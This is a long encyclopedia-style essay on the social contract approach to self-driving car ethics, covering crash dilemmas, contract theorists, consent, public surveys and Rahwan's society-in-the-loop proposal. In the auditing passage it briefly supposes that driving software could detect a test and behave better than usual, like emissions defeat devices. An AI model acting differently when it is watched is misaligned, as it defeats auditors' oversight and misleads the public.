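# The social contract approach to the ethics of self-driving cars

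## Self-driving cars and the idea of a social contract

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. The social contract approach is a family of views about how to choose the moral rules for how that software treats the people it puts at risk. Its adherents hold that these should be the rules the car's society accepts, or would accept under fair conditions. The name comes from political philosophy, where a social contract is a real or imagined agreement among the members of a society that is supposed to justify the rules binding them.

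Most cars that can steer and brake for themselves fall outside the definition of self-driving, which covers only levels 4 and 5 of the six-level scale that engineers use. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scale in detail. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away in limited conditions but must take over when the car asks. A level 4 car needs no one to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for, and a level 5 car has no such restriction.

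Self-driving cars now work as robotaxis, which a company runs and passengers hire by the ride. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Pony.ai reported in a stock-exchange announcement that it had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September (Pony AI, 2026, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries by the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October (虎嗅网, 2026, *小马智行*). Coverage is still patchy and depends on official permission. Waymo had planned to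 open commercially in London in September, but it still had no permit in the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

### What the car decides

Of the decisions self-driving cars face, philosophers have focused most on crash dilemmas, in which every action open to the car harms or endangers someone. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* works through two of these, giving probabilities for the outcomes. In the first, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal on a cliffside road, into the path of a self-driving car with one person inside. If the car holds its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with about a 90% chance of losing control and taking everyone on board over the edge. The car's only alternative is to drive into the cliff wall. Its passenger then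 has about a 10% risk of death and, if he survives, a 50% risk of serious injury, while the bus has about a 99% chance of carrying on unharmed. Holding the lane would cause roughly 28 deaths on average (90% of 31). Hitting the wall would cause about 0.1, plus at most 0.3 if the remaining 1% means the loss of the whole bus.

Almost anyone would choose the wall in that case, except perhaps the person in the car. The danger is harder to distribute in the second case, where a small car with two people in it has stopped across the middle of a country road. A self-driving SUV with one passenger cannot brake in time, and a truck with a human driver is approaching in the other lane.

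| What the SUV does | Risk to its own passenger | Risk to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane and hits the stopped car | Probably a minor injury; about a 10% chance of a moderately serious one | The car's passenger almost certainly dies; its driver very likely suffers a moderate to serious injury |
| Swerves into a concrete wall | About a 30% chance of serious injury and a 2% chance of death | None |
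| Crosses to the far shoulder | About a 10% chance of a minor injury | About a 63% chance that both people in the car die; about a 35% chance of serious injury to the truck driver |

The figures in the last row come from multiplying the probabilities in Berkey's two steps. There is a 70% chance that the truck swerves into the stopped car. If it does, there is a 90% chance that both of that car's occupants die and a 50% chance that the truck driver is seriously injured. The figures leave out a small chance that the truck clips the SUV. A harm-minimising rule, which makes a self-driving car choose the action expected to kill or injure the fewest people, sends the SUV into the wall. A self-protective rule, which puts the car's own passengers first, sends it across the road. Crossing the road is the safest option for the passenger but the deadliest overall, with about 1.26 expected deaths against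 0.02 for the wall.

Crash dilemmas are rare, but the same software constantly distributes risk in ordinary driving. When a car overtakes a cyclist, moving half a metre further out gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Driving faster saves the passenger time but puts most of the extra danger on pedestrians. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, a car at 40 km/h carries about 78% more energy than the same car at 30 km/h. A longer gap behind a motorcycle protects the rider but slows the people behind. Each of these choices matters little on a single trip, but leaving cyclists ten centimetres less room over a million and a half rides a month could well cause a measurable rise in injuries. Settings of this kind probably do more than any crash dilemma to determine who gets hurt.

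Human drivers make all these choices too, but software raises a new moral question for two reasons. First, its designers have time to think. A driver who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a truck acts on reflex, and most people would call the result a misfortune without looking for a principle behind it. The people who design a driving system have months to decide, and they can consult crash data, lawyers and each other. Berkey adds that the car itself can use masses of data that no driver could take in during a split second. Second, a driver's reflex affects one crash, but a setting applies to every car that runs the software, so it can steadily move risk from one group of people to another. If self-driving cars always favour their own passengers, people in ordinary cars will suffer more of the harm when the two kinds collide, a pattern that no individual driver's reflexes could produce.

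Engineers seldom write such rules out case by case, and driving systems instead learn much of their behaviour through training. Pony.ai told investors that its software goes through a later stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises in simulated traffic and adjusts to the results. Berkey thinks this does not change the ethics, since whatever values ought to guide direct programming ought also, as far as possible, to guide the training. That seems right about the choice of values, but training makes it harder to tell whether a car follows the rule that people agreed on.

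### The trolley problem

Crash dilemmas resemble the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can stay on course and kill five workers or steer onto another track and kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, added a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say that the driver may turn but that it would be wrong to push the man, although each act kills one person to save five. The problem is to explain why the two cases differ morally or to show that they do not.

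Researchers applied trolley cases to cars, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online survey that put such choices to millions of people. One objection, from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that trolley cases stipulate what will happen, while a car has only estimates. Berkey replies that it can help to settle a case with certain outcomes before adding risk, and that philosophers can also include risk in the case itself, as he does in his own two. This answers the objection, but it is a weaker response to the worry that relying on trolley cases draws attention away from speed and lane position, where most of the risk lies.

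In *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) distinguish micro-ethics, which concerns morally charged interactions among a few individuals, from macro-ethics, which concerns whole systems and how institutions distribute goods and opportunities. They place the trolley problem in micro-ethics. The social contract approach involves both, because it uses a macro-ethical procedure (agreement among the members of a society) to decide a micro-ethical question (which way the car should swerve).

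### From Hobbes to Scanlon

The classical contract theorists wanted to explain why anyone has a duty to obey a government. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), started from a condition without any common power, in which people of roughly equal strength live in constant fear of one another. Each has reason to give up the liberty to do as he likes, provided the others do the same, and to submit to a sovereign strong enough to hold them all to the agreement. Their motive is self-interest, and enforcement is essential because no one can safely disarm while the neighbours keep their weapons.

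John Locke, in the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), thought that people have rights to life, liberty and property before any government exists, so these rights do not depend on agreement. People consent to government to protect those rights better, and a ruler who violates them forfeits his claim to obedience.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that people stay free under law only when they take part in making it. He holds that the law should express the general will, which aims at the common good and differs from the sum of what individuals want for themselves. A survey about which rule should govern everybody's car comes closer to this idea than one about which car people would like to ride in, because the latter collects private wants. Respondents may still answer the question about rules with their own interests in view.

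Twentieth-century philosophers turned the device from political obedience to justice and morality, and they divided over what the contracting parties are like. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), followed Hobbes. His contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. Each party compares a proposed deal with what it would have if there were no deal, and Gauthier measured what a party gives up by its relative concession:

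(best possible outcome − outcome under the deal) ÷ (best possible outcome − outcome with no deal)

Gauthier argued that rational bargainers settle on the deal that makes the largest relative concession by any party as small as possible. A road user who could gain at most 10 units of safety from an agreement, but gets 6, has conceded four tenths of the possible gain. The theory is attractive because it gives each party a reason to agree without assuming any goodwill, but it also means that people with little to offer can expect little in return. A pedestrian poses hardly any danger to someone in an SUV, and so has hardly any restraint to offer in exchange for theirs. Gauthier barred parties from bargaining with advantages they had gained by making others worse off, which helps the pedestrian somewhat, but the terms still depend on what each side can contribute.

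John Rawls thought that an agreement shaped by bargaining power could not show that its terms were just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties choose from an "original position" behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know which of the affected people they will be, so they cannot tailor the rules to themselves. Rawls used the device to choose principles for the basic institutions of a society. Later writers applied it to driving by putting road users behind the veil.

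T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), let the parties know who they are but gave them a different motive, which is to find rules that they can justify to one another. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon's test compares individuals' complaints one at a time and does not add them up. In the cliffside case, each person on the bus can object to a rule that leaves them with about a 90% chance of death. The passenger in the car can object to a 10% chance of death and a substantial risk of injury. The bus passenger's complaint is much stronger, so the car should steer into the wall, and this would be true even if the bus carried one person instead of 31. The harm-minimising rule leads to the same choice here for a different reason, but the two approaches would disagree where a car could spare many people a slight injury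 by exposing one person to a grave one.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical agreement

These theories also differ over whether people must actually have agreed. Actual agreement is an act such as voting for a law or signing a contract, whereas tacit agreement is inferred from conduct. Locke used tacit agreement to explain how a country's laws could bind people who had never sworn allegiance. He argued that a person consents to a government even by "barely travelling freely on the highway". By that standard, anyone who walks through a city where robotaxis operate has accepted the rules the cars follow.

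David Hume thought it absurd to infer consent from the fact that someone stays when they have no real way to leave. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he can leave only by leaping into the sea. Pedestrians are hardly better placed, since they can avoid sharing the streets with robotaxis only by staying indoors. A passenger who orders a robotaxi when they could easily have taken the bus may have given some consent, but not on behalf of nearby cyclists.

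Hypothetical agreement is what people would accept under stated conditions. Rawls's contract is of this kind, and Dubljević and colleagues stress that the original position is a device for thinking, not a historical event. Hume's complaint does not apply to it, because it does not claim that anyone actually consented, but it faces a different objection. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a stranger would have sold his painting for 100 dollars last week, nobody may take it today and leave the money on the table. Rawls's defenders can accept that the imagined agreement does not bind anyone as a promise does. They use it to work out which rules are fair, and hold that the fairness of the rules gives people a reason to comply. But which rules count as fair then depends on how the philosopher describes the imagined conditions,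 and real road users may not recognise them as rules they would have chosen.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Actual agreement is not sharply separate from public acceptance, a looser notion that researchers can measure. People accept something in this sense if they approve of it, tolerate it or use it. A survey or a sales figure can show public acceptance, but it takes an argument to show that something is morally acceptable, meaning that it deserves approval whatever people think of it.

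If Berkey's argument is sound, the self-protective rule has acceptance among buyers but lacks acceptability. Citing a survey of US residents, he takes it that most consumers would prefer to buy a car that puts its own occupants first, but he argues that manufacturers should refuse to sell one. He reasons that self-driving cars will probably be a luxury at first, so a self-protective rule would shift the dangers of the road from wealthier people onto those who still drive ordinary cars. The premise about wealth is less secure now that anyone in a city with the service can hire a self-driving car for a single ride, though Berkey expects that relying on such rides for every journey would, at least for a time, cost more than running an ordinary car.

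A defender of the social contract approach can reply that the survey asked the wrong question of too few people. Buyers, people in other cars and pedestrians are all parties to the agreement, so society has not accepted a rule that only its beneficiaries approve of. This is a good answer to Berkey's example, but the two ideas still differ. Suppose that everyone on the road, including drivers of old cars, approved of the self-protective rule because each wrongly expected to own a self-driving car within a year. Acceptance would be universal, but the people still driving old cars a decade later would have the same complaint.

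## The case for letting society set the rules

A society can accept a rule and still leave some of its members with a fair complaint, so anyone who wants public acceptance to settle how cars behave has to argue for it. The argument usually runs roughly like this:

1. The rules in a self-driving car's software bind everyone on the road, including people who never chose to deal with the car.
2. Those rules trade some people's safety against other people's.
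3. No moral theory or body of experts commands general agreement on how to make the trade.
4. The society that lives with the risks should therefore decide.

### From shared risk to a shared decision

A self-driving car's settings affect pedestrians who never ride in one. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) compares road tests to research on human subjects, and cites an Uber engineer who likened the company's self-driving cars to "a science experiment". Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent, but nobody could get it from every pedestrian in a city. US rules on emergency medicine address a similar problem, since an unconscious patient cannot agree to join a trial. Doctors may enroll such patients under strict conditions, which include consulting the local community and making their plans and results public. *Mutual Benefit* argues that consent to road testing has to come from the community,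 which can give it only if companies share enough data for people to understand the risks.

That is a reason to consult the public, but not yet a reason to let it decide. Building codes bind everyone too, and hardly anyone wants a vote on the thickness of a beam, because a stronger beam protects everybody in the building. A car's settings often protect one person by putting another at greater risk. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, discuss a self-driving car travelling between a small car and a truck. Its passengers are safer if it keeps closer to the small car, because a collision with the truck would hurt them more. Other people are safer if it keeps closer to the truck, because the truck's occupants are better protected in a collision. Menon and Alexander also cite an estimate that introducing self-driving cars early would prevent 500,000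 road deaths over fifty years. They point out that a total like this doesn't show who dies, so deaths could fall overall while one group's risk went up.

In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine that one model of car kills two pedestrians for every passenger and another kills seven. They ask whether society would accept the difference, and note that many regulators banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some cars, because they did disproportionate harm to people outside the car. The precedent is good, but a ratio is poor evidence of unfairness. Suppose that over the same distance the first model kills 20 passengers and 40 pedestrians, while the second kills 5 passengers and 35 pedestrians. The second has the worse ratio, yet both groups are safer with it. The public would need the absolute numbers to judge the trade-off.

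Experts disagree about how to make these trades, even in simple cases. If they agreed, society could perhaps leave the matter to them, as it does with beams. A book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, uses age as an example. Kantian ethics forbids the car to distinguish between people by their personal features, while a utilitarian would save the younger person, who on average has more life left to enjoy. Individual philosophers also change their minds. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended turning the trolley for many years, then concluded in 2008 that a bystander may not turn it.

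Philosophers' instincts about such cases may be no better than anyone else's. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman that found no level of expertise at which the order and wording of the cases swayed people less. Paulo and colleagues warn that ignoring the majority's judgement entirely would lead to a tyranny of the moral few. They also quote Bonnefon's criticism of the ethics commission that advised the German government on self-driving cars. He did not object to trusting specialists, but thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

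But expertise involves more than instinct. Bonnefon and colleagues grant that ethicists' training lets them think more deeply about these questions and justify their answers better. The public is also divided. According to *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, preferences diverge among the public, experts and people in different countries. So disagreement among experts weakens their claim to decide, but it does not show that anyone else would decide better.

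The argument also needs the premise that people who bear the risks of a contested choice are entitled to a share in making it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026), which studies how to derive a society's consent from that of individuals, starts from a similar assumption, that the legitimacy of a set of options depends on how well it represents and respects the input of the people affected. In its model, society only rules out the indefensible options and leaves the final choice open. A public that decided this way would need to set only the range within which engineers may choose the distance between a car and a cyclist.

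### Adoption, legitimacy and correctness

"Society should decide" can mean three things. The adoption claim is that a rule the public rejects will fail, because people will not buy the cars, ride in them or permit them. The legitimacy claim is that a rule may be imposed on people only if they accept it or have reason to. The correctness claim, the strongest of the three, is that a rule is morally right because it has public acceptance of some specified kind.

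A rule that a parliament passed after open debate might be legitimate but unjust, and people might still refuse to buy the cars. The three claims therefore need separate support. The argument from shared risk mainly supports the legitimacy claim. The adoption claim does not depend on it, since people can refuse a car for bad reasons as well as good ones. The correctness claim needs the further premise that no moral standard exists apart from what people agree on. Disagreement among experts cannot establish that premise, because experts can disagree about questions that have a right answer, as doctors did in the 1980s about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

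Researchers who survey the public often make only the more modest claims. Awad and colleagues make the adoption claim. They want to sort out the ethics of machines partly to avoid a public backlash that would slow down useful technology. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team deny that whatever is popular is right. They want to give policymakers better information about constituents' views, a role they call "modest yet valuable".

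The word "legitimacy" can also mislead. The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted self-driving cars to have "social legitimacy", by which they meant driving in ways that other road users see as fair and courteous. A car could drive this way while following rules that its maker had no right to impose.

### Society-in-the-loop

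In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Rahwan (2017) proposed a way to organise society's part in the decision. He starts from human-in-the-loop, an established engineering arrangement in which a person supervises an automated system. The supervisor notices and corrects mistakes. For example, if a credit-scoring program turns down an adult because someone typed the wrong age, an employee may spot the error from the applicant's photograph. The supervisor is also accountable, so that someone has a reason to prevent harm and can answer for it when it happens.

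This works well when everyone wants the same thing from the system. A pilot who watches over an autopilot does not have to ask the passengers whether they would like to land safely. But a program that controls millions of cars affects people whose interests conflict, and no supervisor can resolve those conflicts merely by watching for errors. Rahwan therefore adds a second stage, in which society negotiates the goals. It has to settle trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and also decide who gets the benefits and who pays the costs. His example of the latter is how to divide the safety gains from driverless cars between passengers and pedestrians. He sums up the proposal in a formula:

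society-in-the-loop = human-in-the-loop + social contract

Rahwan worries that manufacturers will put passengers first because passengers own the cars or pay to use them. Pedestrians would then bear what economists call a negative externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. He compares the problem to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every crash, but nobody could drive anywhere, so regulators look for a balance that society is comfortable with and adjust it as they learn. A self-driving car is harder to regulate because its designers can alter the balance of risk in many ways, not just by changing one number. The balance may also shift as the software learns, without the programmers intending it.

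The third stage is to check that the cars keep to the agreement. Rahwan thinks that publishing the source code would reveal little, because a learning system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. He suggests instead that auditors test the software in simulated traffic to see whether it puts pedestrians or cyclists at too much risk to protect passengers. But the software might detect the test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's "defeat devices" did in emissions tests. Auditors would therefore also have to monitor the cars on real roads, perhaps using other programs. The agreed standard would also change over time, since Rahwan expects technology to change what people accept, as smartphones changed attitudes to privacy.

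The formula helps separate negotiating goals from supervising machines, but it does not specify the contract. Rahwan mentions voting systems, which combine people's actual preferences, and an algorithm by Derek Leben that has the car choose as rational people would behind a veil of ignorance. These could easily give different results. If most people in a city ride in self-driving cars, they might vote to favour passengers, but they might refuse to if they did not know whether they would be inside the car or in front of it.

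His comparison with government has a weak point too. Rahwan writes that citizens do not manage the details of government but can replace the people in charge. Voters have no such power over the head of a robotaxi company, so any control they have over the company must come through regulation, which Rahwan says his scheme requires alongside industry standards.

### How much the public can decide

Rahwan does not want the public to decide everything. He takes seriously a warning from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Nobody can know enough about every policy question, and even a medical expert is a layperson on monetary policy. Lippmann thought the public's proper job was to check the use of power, relying on disagreeing experts and journalists to explain the issues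 in terms it could understand.

Rahwan replies that the public also shapes moral values and norms, a role Lippmann overlooked. Experts can influence those values by supplying facts, such as that exercise is healthy, but they cannot dictate what a society should value. The public's values should help set the standards by which it judges experts and algorithms.

This suggests a sensible division of labour. Engineers can estimate how much danger giving cyclists more room would create for passengers, and the public can say how much extra danger to passengers is worth accepting. But the two jobs overlap, because people's views about a trade-off often depend on how large they think the risks are. In his reply, Rahwan also moves quickly from a fact about where norms come from to a conclusion about who should set the standards. Advertising and habit shape norms too, and nobody thinks this gives advertisers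 a right to decide how cars distribute risk. He therefore needs the legitimacy claim to support his conclusion.

### The ethical opt-out

Bonnefon and colleagues offer a more practical reason for listening to the public. Even if ethicists all agreed on the harm-minimising rule, surveys suggest that many people would refuse to buy a car that followed it, because it would sometimes endanger its own passengers. The rule would then save few lives. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the "ethical opt-out", and note that people can also decline to register as organ donors or vote against judges who use sentencing algorithms.

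Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harm-minimising rule would prevent 900 deaths a year if everyone used self-driving cars, and a self-protective rule would prevent 800. Suppose also that a fifth of people would use cars with the harm-minimising rule, and nine tenths would use cars with the self-protective one. If the lives saved rise in proportion to use, the harm-minimising rule would prevent 180 deaths a year and the self-protective rule 720. Someone who cared only about reducing deaths would therefore have to choose the self-protective rule.

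That person would not need to believe that the public has any moral insight or any right to decide. In this argument, public opinion is only an obstacle to adopting a good rule, so the argument supports the adoption claim but not the other two. Bonnefon and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about whether to adjust the rules to suit the public or persuade the public to accept different ones. Either way, they argue, policymakers need to know what people find acceptable.

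A company could even keep most customers from opting out by not telling them what rule its robotaxis follow. Bonnefon and colleagues observe that most people are happy to use products driven by AI as long as they are not fully aware of doing so. Secrecy would solve the adoption problem but make the legitimacy problem worse.

Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether asking people about crash dilemmas puts them off self-driving cars. They recruited 400 people in the US, of whom 369 finished the survey, and focused on the 264 who had never heard of the dilemmas. Half read three dilemmas before answering questions about self-driving cars, and half answered the questions first. On a seven-point scale of willingness to buy one, the 95% confidence intervals were nearly the same, at 2.7 to 3.3 for those who read the dilemmas first and 2.8 to 3.4 for the others. Perceived safety also barely differed.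 Excitement was somewhat lower among those who had read the dilemmas, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). These results are somewhat reassuring about discussing the dilemmas in public, but they do not show how people would react to a rule, because the researchers did not tell anyone which rule the cars would follow.

Some people also have more power to opt out than others. A customer who dislikes a rule can refuse to buy the car, but a pedestrian who dislikes it still has to share the road with the car, and can only vote or protest. A manufacturer that worried only about opt-outs would focus mostly on passengers, who already have the most influence over it.

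### Agreeing on new rules

Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute MTA SZTAKI, comes closer to the correctness claim. For self-driving cars, he adopts contractarianism, which bases rules on a bargain among self-interested parties, but he does not insist on it for the rest of life. He concludes that the industry should stop looking for moral truths about old dilemmas and instead propose new rules and ask all road users to consent to them. He also makes an adoption claim, predicting that fully self-driving cars will spread only on the basis of compromise.

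Héder expects compromise to be easier on the road than in most disputes because people switch roles. The same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take a self-driving cab in the evening. This would strengthen pedestrians' weak bargaining position, because a driver who will be on foot an hour later has a selfish reason to protect them. But some people switch roles less than others. Children never drive, and people who cannot afford robotaxis will encounter many more of them than they ride in. Menon and Alexander cite a study in Singapore in which high-income city residents, the people most likely to benefit from self-driving cars, were also more willing to accept the risks.

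Héder proposes that in an emergency the car should brake hard but never swerve. He thinks most people favour swerving to save the larger group only until they consider the consequences. If cars swerved, someone could murder a car's passengers by jumping in front of it or by tricking its sensors into detecting a crowd. A pedestrian might also leap aside in the same direction as the car. A car that only brakes is predictable, and its software does not have to estimate how many people are in front of it. Héder compares the rule to a red light, at which drivers stop even when the road is empty for kilometres. He adds that pedestrians had to give up parts of the street when cars arrived, but got traffic lights in return.

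The rule looks much worse in Berkey's cliffside case. A car that never swerves stays in the path of the bus, and unless braking changes the odds, everyone on the bus will probably die so that the car's one passenger can avoid a much smaller risk. Héder admits that his rule would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented. He responds that people will learn how the cars behave and change the conditions that produce such emergencies. That is plausible for pedestrians who step out without looking, but he gives no data, and the bus in Berkey's case was avoiding an animal.

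There are also engineering reasons for the rule. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, also argues that cars should brake by default. Other road users may react unpredictably to a swerve, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its software never detected. But he defends the default only until cars can manage such uncertainties, whereas Héder wants a fixed promise.

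Neither version covers ordinary driving. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, argues that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions that arise there. A promise never to swerve does not settle how much room a car should give a cyclist.

### Who could refuse?

Héder would ask road users for their consent. A company might prefer to infer it from their use of the street, as Locke did with travellers on the highway. But Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Pedestrians who think they have every right to be on the street are therefore not agreeing to a company's terms by crossing it.

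Hume's example of a usurper is even more damaging. He imagines one who rules for ten or a dozen years without any hint of revolt, because his troops keep such good order. If living quietly under a government amounted to consent, the people would have consented to the usurper as fully as to the prince they wanted back. Pedestrians would likewise go on crossing the street whether the cars followed a harm-minimising rule or a self-protective one, so their crossing cannot be evidence that they accept the rule they have.

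Hume finds the truest tacit consent in a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The nearest equivalent for self-driving cars is a robotaxi passenger who has read the company's rules. Menon and Alexander think developers should inform everyone their rules affect. If a company puts passengers ahead of pedestrians, they think it should tell both groups, since neither can give informed consent otherwise. But pedestrians who know about the rule still have no way to refuse it, so the passengers it favours would have the best claim to have consented.

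An advocate of self-driving cars can object that this standard is too strict. As Menon and Alexander acknowledge, road users never explicitly consented to the risks that human drivers pose either. This would probably not have troubled Hume, who did not think authority needed consent. He thought people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. Saying that they promised to obey explains nothing further, because people should keep promises for the same reason. By this reasoning, if a rule makes the streets safer for everyone, that is reason enough to follow it.

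This is a serious challenge to the legitimacy claim, but it is a better argument for having some common rule than for any particular one. Hume says that the general duty to obey is very strong, but that which ruler to obey is often "uncertain and dubious". Many different settings would make the streets tolerably safe, and they would distribute the remaining danger differently. Consent could help to choose among them. Hume called the people's consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, though he thought it hardly ever did.

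The same essay gives some support to the correctness claim. Hume ends by arguing that only general opinion can settle a moral controversy. He uses this premise against the contract theorists, since most of mankind had never believed that authority rests on consent. If most people thought that engineers should choose the rules for cars, the same premise would count against letting the public choose them.

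Individuals on the street can seldom refuse the rules a company sets for its self-driving cars, but a community sometimes can. A city or a national regulator can withhold a permit, and Waymo had to wait for permission to open in London. This power to refuse makes the legitimacy claim more practical: a company may impose its rules if the people affected had the information and the power to turn them down together. But a community's consent is not the consent of each member. Hume remarked that when England changed its monarch in 1688–89, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* requires that no option receive society's consent if only a few voters consent to it. This would block a rule that suited only the manufacturers, but not a rule that nine voters in ten supported and that endangered the tenth, a cyclist.

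## Rules that people approve of but would not buy

A community that can refuse a company's rules still has to decide which rules it wants, and its members may choose differently as voters and as customers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found this split among Americans, most of whom approved of the harm-minimising rule but were reluctant to buy a car that followed it. *Science* published the work in 2016, and much of the later debate about self-driving cars starts from it.

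### The 2015 surveys

The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with samples totaling 1,928. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each of them 25 cents. These participants do not necessarily represent the country. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scene they had just read, typically about a tenth of the sample. In the table, figures without a percentage sign are ratings or points out of 100.

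| Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Whether a car should kill its one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, imagining a relative on board | Median of 50 for a self-protective car, 19 for a harm-minimising one |
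| 267 | How to divide 100 points among several rules | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 376 | Whether the law should require the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 in every version |
| 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

The survey about relatives asked people to imagine a family member in the car with them. In the version that *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gave to language models, you and a family member are driving over a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can go through the barrier into the river, killing you both, or carry on and kill all 20. The people surveyed still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality (95% confidence interval 54 to 66),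 but they did not want to own a car that would make it.

Some of this reluctance probably comes from wanting to protect one's family. In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, Kahl (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the harm-minimising car, and that most cars carry only one person, since average occupancy is well below 1.5. But family does not entirely explain the gap between approving and buying. When people divided points among rules, the car that killed "its own passenger" to save ten people still dropped from 50 points to 33 when they were asked about buying.

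The results on regulation are more awkward for anyone who wants society to set the rule. People were more willing to impose the sacrifice on software than on human drivers, but even where software could save ten lives, the confidence interval for their average agreement was only 33 to 46. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, later described a conflict between citizens, who want cars to save the greater number, and consumers, who want protection. That division doesn't quite fit these results, because deciding whether to pass a law is a citizen's job, and the same public that called the sacrifice moral did not want a law requiring it.

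Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but might also increase deaths by putting people off buying self-driving cars. If sales followed the two medians in the last row, a regulated car would have to prevent about 2.8 times as many deaths as an unregulated one to make up for the lost buyers (59 ÷ 21). No harm-minimising rule could do that if crash dilemmas are as rare as most people think. But ratings are a poor guide to sales, especially when people have just read a story in which the car kills them. The researchers also warned that the gap might not last, because it reflected opinion when the issue was new to the public.

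Shariff and colleagues suggest talking to buyers about absolute risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver's annual chance of dying is 100 in a million in an ordinary car, 9 in a million in a self-protective car and 10 in a million in a harm-minimising one. A buyer who hears only that the harm-minimising car is more dangerous than the self-protective one may stay with the ordinary car, which is ten times as dangerous as the harm-minimising one. Shariff and colleagues also hope that owners will want to show off their virtue, as Toyota Prius drivers did with the car's distinctive shape.

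### Later evidence

Researchers still treat the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy as real. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) starts from the finding that many people accept a harm-minimising program but do not want to buy a machine that would certainly sacrifice them in a dilemma. Most other later studies test only part of this pattern, because they do not ask participants to choose a car.

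Later experiments support the finding that people approve of these rules. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and, in one condition, let them sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared as many people as possible. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, a recent laboratory experiment with 34 participants, people preferred to save the larger group and to sacrifice a car's passengers before pedestrians. Neither experiment provides much evidence about what people would pay for.

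People tend to protect themselves when they can intervene. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants could take over from a self-driving car, and did so significantly more often when it was about to sacrifice the driver than when it was about to sacrifice pedestrians. This was true in both the video and text versions. One of the self-driving experts interviewed for *All things equal* openly favoured self-protection, and thought that drivers are selfish by nature and that cars should behave as drivers would.

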